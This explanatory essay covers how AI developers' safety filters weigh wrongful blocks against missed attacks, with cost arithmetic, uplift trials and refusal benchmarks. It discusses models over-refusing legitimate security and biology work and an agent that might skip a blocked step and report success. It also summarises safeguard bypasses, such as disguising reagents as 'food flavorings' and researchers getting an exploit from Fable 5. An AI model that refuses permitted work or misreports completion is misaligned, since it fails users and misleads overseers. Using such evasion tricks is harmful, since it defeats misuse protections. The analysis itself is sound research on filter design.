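# Telling rare legitimate users from adversaries in AI safety filtering

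## Why honest requests can look like attacks

A safety filter is any automated check that decides whether an AI model may answer a request. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these filters to keep people from using the models to break into computers, build weapons or commit fraud. The filters also stop people with legitimate aims, such as an analyst taking apart the malicious software that has shut down a hospital or a virologist trying to grow a pathogen in the laboratory. Such requests make up a tiny part of all traffic and read much like an attacker's.

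Honest requests can look like attacks when they involve dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives two medical examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of its most capable models. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every request about growing pathogens or isolating venom components would also block researchers doing this kind of work.

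### Where the filtering happens

A request usually passes through more than one kind of filter. One is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until the model itself declines similar requests. Another is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores a request or an exchange for likely harm. An input classifier scores the user's prompt, an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and an exchange classifier scores the prompt and answer together. Account review comes later, when the developer reviews what a user has asked across many conversations.

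OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes all of these layers around a single model. A fast classifier scans every conversation for sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Flagged conversations go to a slower model, which classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, further classifiers monitor the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and pause the answer partway through while another check runs. Accounts that reach a set level of risk may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, after which OpenAI may tighten the account's filter, suspend the account or ban it. OpenAI calls this last step "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may catch valuable defensive work.

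Anthropic's Fable 5 sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, a model less skilled in biology, instead of refusing them. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

### From score to block

A classifier's output is a number. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one of the simplest designs, a linear probe, which computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *v* + *b*)

Here *v* is the list of activations at some point in the answer, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. A result near 1 means the exchange resembles the harmful ones in the training data. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter blocks any exchange that scores above it.

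Developers have to choose the threshold, because the mathematics does not determine it. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran their early classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and chose the threshold that would refuse 0.1% of them. A later design first screens traffic with a classifier that uses little compute. This classifier flags about 10% of traffic, which does honest users little harm because flagged exchanges only go on to a better classifier that uses more compute. By Anthropic's own count, the finished system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

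Wherever the threshold sits, the filter can stop an honest request (a wrongful block, or false positive) or let a harmful one through (a missed attack, or false negative). Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases wrongful blocks, and developers sometimes do this on purpose. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are probably benign so that fewer attacks get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin.

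The share of blocked requests that are honest depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. Suppose a million requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 95 of those and blocks only 0.05% of the rest still blocks about 500 honest requests. Roughly five in six blocked requests are therefore honest, despite the filter's low error rate. The base rate also differs between groups of requests, and may be far higher among questions about making a virus spread than among questions about cooking.

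Nobody can look up the base rate, either. McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that Anthropic had found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. The company could not be sure whether the people behind them intended harm or were doing legitimate science.

### One question, two askers

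Malware often arranges for the computer to start it again after a reboot, which security specialists call persistence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "how does this persistence mechanism work?" An incident responder, the person an organisation calls in after a break-in, might ask a model this after finding such a program on a server. The responder needs the answer because a clean-up that misses the mechanism leaves the intruder in place after the next restart. An intruder who has just got into a different server might ask the same question in order to stay there, and the same correct answer would serve both of them.

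A written policy does not solve the problem. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. It put persistence under "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers were meant to block, and incident response and malware reverse engineering under benign use, which they were meant to allow. The responder's question about persistence fits both categories. Anthropic says the honest case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", but a question typed into a chat window either omits these facts or states them without proof.

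Many wrongful blocks are easier to fix than this one. They have at least three causes, and the cause determines whether better training can help.

### Too few examples

When a classifier has very few labelled examples of an honest use, its score for that use depends on the most similar examples in its training data. If the use resembles an attack, those examples are likely to be attacks.

Calibrating the threshold on general traffic does not correct the mistake. If a profession accounts for one conversation in 100,000 and the filter blocks all of its questions, the overall block rate rises by a thousandth of a percentage point, which nobody watching the average would notice. But the group block rate, the share of honest requests from that profession that the filter blocks, would be 100%.

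Public safety data has gaps of this sort. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used an existing collection of unsafe prompts to build a test covering seven kinds of harm and six kinds of task. Some combinations of harm and task were so sparse in the collection that they had a model write extra material for them.

More and better training examples help. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It then consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier on new data that followed those rules. In Anthropic's own tests, fallbacks to a weaker model on biology queries dropped by about 85%. The examples account for only part of that drop, because the company also narrowed what it wanted to block. Queries on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to the weaker model.

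### Vocabulary in place of purpose

A filter can also learn the wrong cues when it has plenty of data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to refusal training, which pairs each harmful request as a whole with a refusal. The model therefore learns to associate refusal with the harmless parts of the request too. For example, training on a request for help with a fake testimonial video can lead it to treat "can you help me" and "create a video" as reasons to decline.

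In one experiment, researchers rewrote the harmful requests in a training set to remove only the harm. For example, a request for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for instructions on opening one legally and securely. Before safety training, a small Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them, and after training on both harmful and harmless examples, it refused 71%. The further they reworded a request away from the original, the less often the model refused it.

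The same study shows how far training can reduce mistaken refusals. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 generic harmless examples with 248 built from the cleaned-up requests. With the small, closely matched set, the Llama model's refusals of school mathematics problems dropped from 96% to 1%. On a harder benchmark, made of harmless requests that sound dangerous, they dropped from nearly 100% to 59%. However, on one set of harmful prompts, the share that got past the model rose from 1.4% to 8%. These were small, older models, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The mechanism is more likely to carry over. Campbell and colleagues studied larger commercial and open models in a cyber defence competition and found that they refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as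 often as neutral ones.

Newer models are also sensitive to wording, which leads them to miss attacks as well as wrongly block legitimate requests. OpenSafeIntent contains 115 sets of prompts. Each set frames the same task as benign, ambiguous or malicious, and includes four rewordings of the ambiguous version that keep its meaning. Uppaal and colleagues found that small changes in wording could switch a model's answer between safe and unsafe. A filter that tracked purpose would not behave this way. Developers can use matched examples like these in training.

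### Identical text

Neither remedy touches the persistence question. Let *r* be the base rate, *A*(*x*) the probability that an attacker sends the text *x*, and *H*(*x*) the probability that an honest user sends it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular sender means harm:

P(harm | *x*) = *r* · *A*(*x*) / [*r* · *A*(*x*) + (1 − *r*) · *H*(*x*)]

If attackers and honest users are equally likely to send the text, the expression reduces to *r*, and the developer learns nothing from reading it. If the base rate is 1% and attackers are five times as likely as honest users to send the text, the probability that a sender is an attacker is still only about 5%, so about 95 of every 100 people who send it are honest.

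A filter that receives only the text has to give the same score to everyone who sends the same text. Suppose 1,000 people ask the persistence question in a month and ten of them are intruders. Blocking the question produces 990 wrongful blocks, and allowing it produces ten missed attacks. Blocking half of the senders at random produces about 495 wrongful blocks and five missed attacks. More training data would only repeat the same sentence, sometimes labelled honest and sometimes hostile. Statisticians call the error that remains even for the best possible classifier irreducible error. Reducible error comes from problems such as having too few examples or relying too heavily on particular words.

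Non-specialists face this problem too. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, pairs the same question with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, a camper preparing for a trip might ask how to make fire without matches, but so might someone with a malicious motive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball (2025) proves that, for some models, attackers can construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from benign ones, even though the prompts differ.

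This part of the error also grows because attackers adapt their wording. Once a filter reliably catches requests that sound like attacks, a sensible attacker writes requests that sound like ordinary work. This may not take much skill. According to IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, the threat-intelligence team Cisco Talos studied real attackers' prompts and found mostly simple claims of permission, often presented as security testing. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research. Each imitation raises *A*(*x*) for texts that honest people send and makes a truthful claim of authority weaker evidence.

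"Irreducible" means irreducible given what the filter receives. Attackers had learned to make a model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so a classifier that read only the answer found nothing wrong. When Cunningham and colleagues gave the classifier the prompt as well, testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, less than half the rate under the older arrangement, which had 13 in 695,000. Earlier conversations or proof of identity can also distinguish users who send identical requests, though Anthropic was still unsure about the 35 research efforts after account review.

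### Two kinds of rare honest user

Two groups are most exposed to these errors. The first is professionals whose daily work is sensitive, such as incident responders, penetration testers and virologists. They send difficult requests repeatedly, and a block can come when they most need help. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026, during a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. Talos belongs to a firm that sells security products and has an interest in looser limits for defenders, but the case is a clear example of the problem responders face.

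The other group is ordinary people in uncommon situations. A tenant whose landlord has illegally changed the locks may ask the same question about defeating a lock as a burglar. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, treats such help as dual-use if someone could use the knowledge in the answer to do harm in a completely different setting. By that test, knowledge of how to defeat locks is dual-use, however good the tenant's reasons.

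The two groups need different remedies. Identity checks can help professionals a good deal, because they have an employer and often a licence. Professionals also make many similar requests, from which a developer can build training examples. Identity checks can do little for the tenant, who has no relevant credential. The tenant also asks only once and may never come back to complain.

### When a software agent asks

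A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the question, explain it or do the job by hand. Increasingly, requests come from agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent responding to an intrusion may be unable to do any of these things. It could skip the blocked step and report the task complete while the system stays exposed. Their data came from single questions typed by people, so they did not test this claim on agents.

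If a job takes 20 requests and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, the job has about a one-in-three chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, the requests within a job resemble each other, so blocks would tend to cluster. Many jobs would finish without a block, while those in sensitive fields would stop repeatedly.

Silent failure is avoidable if the filter reports its refusals. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic promised that, for at least one of Fable 5's safeguards, flagged requests sent by software would return a reason for the refusal. An agent that receives a reason can pass the step to a person or another model. Rewording the request and trying again is riskier, because OpenAI treats repeated attempts at some kinds of security work as a signal that can lead it to restrict an account.

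## Weighing a wrongful block against a missed attack

When an incident responder and an intruder send the same question, the filter will treat one of them wrongly, and the developer has to choose which. The choice should depend on how likely the request is to be harmful and how much harm each mistake would do. The arithmetic is simple, but quantifying the harm is much harder, and people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree completely about how strict a filter should be.

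### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the filter receives. Let *c* be the cost of a wrongful block and *m* the cost of a missed attack, both in the same unit, such as dollars. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) · *c*. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* · *m*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *p* · *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *c*, which rearranges to

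*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If a missed attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests near that threshold are honest. If the ratio is 100, the threshold is about 1%, and if it is 10, about 9%. Suppose ten of every 1,000 people who ask how a persistence mechanism works are intruders. Blocking the question does less harm overall than answering it only if a missed attack is more than 99 times as harmful as a wrongful block.

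The developer has to convert a classifier's score to *p* before applying the rule, because the score depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the training data. If a well-calibrated classifier was trained on equal numbers of each, a score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as likely to appear among harmful examples as among harmless ones. In live traffic where one request in 100,000 is harmful, that score corresponds to a *p* of only about 1 in 11,000. The conversion requires an estimate of the base rate, which nobody knows well. Checking whether some type of request is harmful one time in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of examples for which the developer knew the sender's intent.

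### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter blocks 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the honest ones, a rate close to the share of live traffic that Anthropic's newer classifier system flagged. The filter then makes about 5,000 wrongful blocks and 95 correct ones a day, so under 2% of its blocks are correct.

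Whether this filter is worth using depends on the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a wrongful block, *c*. With a ratio of 10,000, letting all 100 attacks through would cost 1,000,000*c* a day. With the filter on, the five missed attacks cost 50,000*c* and the wrongful blocks cost 5,000*c*, for a total of 55,000*c*. At that ratio, the developer should accept up to 10,000 more wrongful blocks a day to catch one more attack. With a ratio of 20, the 100 attacks would cost only 2,000*c* without the filter, while the total with it would be 5,100*c*, so the service would be better off without it. The break-even ratio is about 53.

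The totals also don't show who is being blocked. Suppose security professionals send 20,000 of the 10 million requests and the filter wrongly blocks 4,000 of those, a group block rate of 20%. The remaining 1,000 wrongful blocks are spread over everyone else's 9.98 million requests, a rate of about 0.01%. The overall rate is still 0.05%, even though security professionals send only 0.2% of the requests and receive 80% of the wrongful blocks.

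Developers tend to publish the overall figure. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5, it restricted the model's help with developing frontier language models and estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. That figure doesn't show how much of an AI researcher's work the restriction would affect. Anthropic later made the restriction visible to the people it affected and apologised, telling Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Tech Jack Solutions quotes another early figure from Anthropic, that Fable 5's classifiers triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It points out that this average means little to users whose queries are the type that trigger the fallback.

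### What a wrongful block costs

In an emergency, the main harm from a wrongful block is delay. During the Hugging Face breach, for example, a refusal held up the analysis of forensic data. Campbell and colleagues argue that defenders don't have time to rephrase their prompts during an incident, and the models they studied refused most often on urgent work such as hardening systems and analysing malware. They base their argument about delay on counts of refusals, which don't measure how much damage an intruder did in the extra minutes.

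If the developer knows that a request is urgent, the rule can account for that. Suppose a missed attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary wrongful block, but a wrongful block during a live intrusion does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The probability of an attack needed to justify blocking the request then rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A filter with a single threshold cannot make this adjustment.

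Researchers who are wrongly blocked do their work more slowly, do it with a weaker tool or never start it. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. These are self-reports from an exercise run for the developer, and nobody repeated the task without the model, but they suggest that for some research *c* is far more than a few minutes of annoyance.

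Some blocked users switch to another model. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes a molecular biologist asking six model set-ups about a method for breaking open human cells in clinical samples so that the microbes' DNA is easier to study. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, earned the highest grade, 85%, and one of those answers cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal. The test used only one question, and the biologist who wrote it also graded the replies, so it is weak evidence about which models are best, but it shows how cheaply an honest user can replace a model that refuses.

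Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* includes a similar anecdote from software. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. Perla has a stake in this because a routing business benefits when customers spread their work over several models. Neither account reports how many people left or where they went.

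Wrongful blocks also do more harm when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Five thousand users who each lose one request in a year will hardly notice, but a security analyst who loses one request in five will stop planning work around the tool, and so also lose the four that the filter would have allowed. Multiplying the number of wrongful blocks by an average *c* misses this effect, so it understates the harm from a filter with a low overall block rate but a high block rate for one group.

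### The case for blocking heavily

Anthropic knew that its near-total block on biology queries at Fable 5's launch would stop honest users. It says it accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and because it had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor "could not find anywhere else". The company also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judges that several states probably maintain active chemical and biological weapons programmes.

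Forecasts give some idea of the size of *m*. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and specialists in biosecurity and virology. They asked how likely it was that in 2028 humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a future trial in which access to language models made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks.

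Raising the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.4 percentage points adds an expected cost of $4 billion. Wrongly blocking 5,000 people a day comes to about 1.8 million blocks a year, which at $100 each would cost about $180 million. On these numbers, a filter would pay for itself if it removed about one-twentieth of the added risk. But the $100 is invented, and the forecasts are very uncertain. The middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The respondents were also treating the imagined trial as a sign of danger in general, not estimating how much risk one company's filter would remove.

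Another argument for heavy blocking is that the harm from a wrongful block is easier to reverse than the harm from a missed attack. A developer can loosen a filter that is too strict, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier about two months after launch, but it cannot take back help that someone has already used to make a weapon. This favours starting strict and loosening later, particularly when the developer knows little about a new model. However, loosening later does not help people who had an urgent need in the meantime, and the approach only works if the developer does loosen the filter.

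How much a wrongful block harms a user also depends on the alternative to the strict filter. Anthropic says that without its broad classifier it would have held Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the blocked biologists lost little, because they would not have had the model anyway, and users in other fields gained a good deal. Once the model is on sale, the fairer comparison is with a more precise filter, and every block that such a filter would avoid counts as a loss. Falling back to a weaker model also lowers *c*, because a blocked user still gets an answer.

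### Whether attackers can go elsewhere

Blocking an attacker achieves little if the attacker can get the same help from another model. The cost rule can include this objection, because *m* should count only the harm that blocking prevents. Let *D* be the damage from a successful attack, *s*₁ the attacker's chance of success with the filtered model's help and *s*₀ the chance with the best alternative. Then

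*m* = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) · *D*

The difference *s*₁ − *s*₀ measures uplift. Suppose the attack would do $1 billion in damage and a wrongful block costs $100. If the model raises the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 10.1%, then *m* is $1 million and the developer should block when the probability that the user is an attacker reaches about 1 in 10,000. If the model raises the chance of success to 30%, then *m* is $200 million and the threshold falls to 1 in 2 million. If the model does not raise the chance of success, blocking prevents no damage, so any cost to honest users is wasted.

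Honest users can also switch models, which reduces *c*. If a substitute serves both sides equally well, the ratio of *m* to *c*, and therefore the threshold, may stay about the same. The objection is strongest when attackers can switch more easily than honest users. Campbell and colleagues argue that this is the case in cybersecurity, where attackers can pick models without safeguards or train the refusals out, while defenders have to use tools their organisations approve.

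A dispute over Fable 5 shows how little a bypass can add to what an attacker could already do. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself when it wanted to get its product back on sale, but they are specific enough for others to check.

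By the formula, *m* for these requests was close to zero, but the consequences were large. The government imposed export controls, and because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, it suspended the model for everyone for 19 days. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but, according to the company, also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A developer that expects governments and the press to react this way has a reason to block even requests that would give an attacker no real advantage, because that reaction adds to its own losses from a missed attack.

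Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring each new bypass partly by capability gain, meaning how much more a user can do with it than with existing tools, including weaker models. Also using such a score to set the filter would bring *m* closer to the harm that blocking prevents.

In biology, someone refused by one model can also try others, because developers set different limits. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, built a set of 542 expert-written prompts to test which biological questions models refuse. They warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which someone assembles harmful information by asking several models and using whichever one answers. A strict developer's refusals then prevent less misuse, while its wrongful blocks still do as much harm to legitimate users.

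Comparing a new model with existing ones can understate the risk of releasing it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam, the company's new model, gave novices more help than the already available Kimi K3 in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The company used the result in judging how much risk the release would add. The trial had no laboratory component, and its result was not statistically significant, which in a small trial is poor evidence that two models are equally risky. Even with perfect measurements, if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each release can look harmless while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

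The usual reply to the substitution argument is that the best models can do things the alternatives cannot. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They analysed test results across generations of models and found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. An attacker who had to settle for an older model would lose help with those tasks. But a high test score doesn't necessarily mean that a model would help someone make a working virus, and the best way to find out how much it would help is to study people working in a laboratory.

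### Novices in the laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

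Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a result just short of significance. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

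So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was good evidence against a very large effect for novices using the models of that summer, but much weaker evidence that there was no effect. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

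Most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had predicted a higher result. The median prediction for the group with models was 27%. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. After seeing the outcome, respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their analysis shows that much of the failure happened on the computer, where the models often gave bad advice, before the participants' skill at the bench came into it. A common explanation for the result had been tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing laboratory work and cannot easily get from text. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with models as having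 requested the right fragments, but many of them had requested several fragments, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their final attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift, though novices given better advice may just fail at the next difficult step. Even so, a developer in late 2026 cannot use the 2025 result to estimate how much its current model would help a novice.

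Models already helped novices substantially on tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models, mostly from the first half of 2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without models on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, so the filters of the time were not preventing much of this help.

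The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these results and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also describes research showing that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Many of the 2025 participants lacked accurate guidance, although the trial does not show how many of them could have carried it out.

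### Skilled users

Novices may be the wrong people to study. Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological misuse described five cases of users evading the company's controls, and McPhillips notes that these users were working scientists. If some of them meant harm, the uplift that matters is how much a model helps someone who already knows how to run a laboratory.

Much of the evidence on how much a model could help an attacker comes from small panels. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model without safeguards, and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model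 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It assumes that the model can, and judges the remaining risk with safeguards in place to be low but "still not negligible".

MCNAIR, an outside review of the same assessment, objects that these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. With panels this small, replacing one reviewer could change the result in either direction. Anthropic relied partly on these ratings to conclude that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, so the objection should worry both people who think its filters are too loose and those who think they are too strict.

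Users who knew how to challenge the model also caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried them forward. Anthropic's reviewers found errors such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten and doses that turned out to be guesses. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether models can plan a complete DNA assembly experiment, similarly found that failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and that only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see what was wrong.

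If that is right, present models help trained biologists more than novices, whatever the biologists intend. This raises *m* for the few who want to build a weapon and *c* for the many who want to do research. A filter that blocks a whole field because its experts could misuse the model therefore does the most harm to the honest users whom the model would help most.

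## Deciding which uses to allow, restrict or refuse

Applying the cost rule exactly requires a probability of harm and two costs for every kind of request, and nobody has those numbers. Developers instead sort uses into groups and write a policy for how the filter should handle each group. Without a policy, nobody can count the filter's mistakes. Suppose a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weak points, asks for code that exploits a known flaw, and the filter blocks the request. The block is an error if the policy allows such requests, but if the policy forbids them, the filter worked as designed, even though an honest user got no answer.

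Anthropic has published a cybersecurity policy that sorts requests mainly by activity. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has published a biology policy that sorts them by who should get the answer.

### What attackers gain and what defenders gain

Anthropic's July 2026 list for Fable 5 has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
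| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, testing industrial control systems, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
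| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, incident response, taking malware apart, education | Allow |

The categories depend on how much each use helps attackers compared with defenders. According to Anthropic, prohibited uses help attackers far more, while benign uses improve an organisation's security with almost no chance of abuse. High-risk dual-use work is routine for security professionals, but much of it deliberately imitates an attack.

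This compares the two harms in the cost rule but leaves out *p*, the probability that the person asking is an attacker. If allowing an attacker's request does ten times as much harm as blocking a defender's, but only one asker in 100 is an attacker, allowing the use still does less harm than blocking it. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software. It prohibits them because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks. But *p* is the share of people asking about a technique who are attackers, not the share of attacks that involve it.

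Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix software flaws that many widely available models can also find, but it wants to block searches for flaws that only top experts could find. This distinction is based on uplift, so a blocked request can become allowed when a competitor releases a better model. It is also hard to enforce, because a filter has to act before anyone knows how difficult the flaw is to find.

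### Who should get the answer

SecureBio's policy is part of BioTIER, its benchmark of 542 prompts. Marshall and colleagues divided the prompts into three sets according to their potential for misuse and their importance to science:

- **Refuse to everyone (249 prompts).** These cover subjects such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, or getting hold of controlled pathogens illegally. Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove this material from training data. The only exception is for specially vetted people who test the safeguards.
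- **Answer verified researchers (149 prompts).** These cover dual-use laboratory work, such as general methods for engineering viruses or isolating them from environmental samples.
- **Always answer (144 prompts).** These cover 24 themes with six prompts each. Ten of the themes are "close to boundary", meaning harmless questions about risky subjects, such as the history of biological weapons programmes or how epidemiologists measure transmission.

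Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then looked for themes and organisms it had missed and wrote more prompts to cover them. It varied the prompts' length, tone and directness so that a model could not do well just by reacting to words such as "weaponization".

BioTIER left out any prompt its reviewers could not agree on, so it probably makes the boundary look more settled than it is among biologists.

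### How 52 models compared with BioTIER

Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues ran the prompts on 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Three smaller language models voted on whether each reply contained the substance of what the user asked for. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer.

Refusal rates on the 398 restricted prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Fable 5 was not tested. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues report that funders had no say in the taxonomy, the prompts or the analysis.

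SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary for general readers, attributes most mistaken refusals to misjudgements at the edge of risky subjects. The detailed results mostly support this. Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 harmless prompts in at least seven of ten runs. These were 23 of the 60 prompts close to the boundary (38%) and ten of the 84 on ordinary biology (12%). But those ten included half of the prompts on protein engineering, a large field with many medical uses.

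A model can refuse dangerous requests more often without refusing harmless ones more often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the restricted prompts in May and 73.5% in July, after Google apparently changed its safeguards, while its answer rate on the harmless prompts changed by at most about two percentage points.

These scores are a poor guide to how a model treats working scientists. The harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, so the benchmark gives little weight to detailed, practical questions from honest researchers. The refusal score is also calculated as if every user were an unverified member of the public, although a verified researcher should be able to ask more than a third of the restricted prompts (149 of 398). A high refusal score therefore partly measures how often the model will refuse a virologist who has no way to get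 verified.

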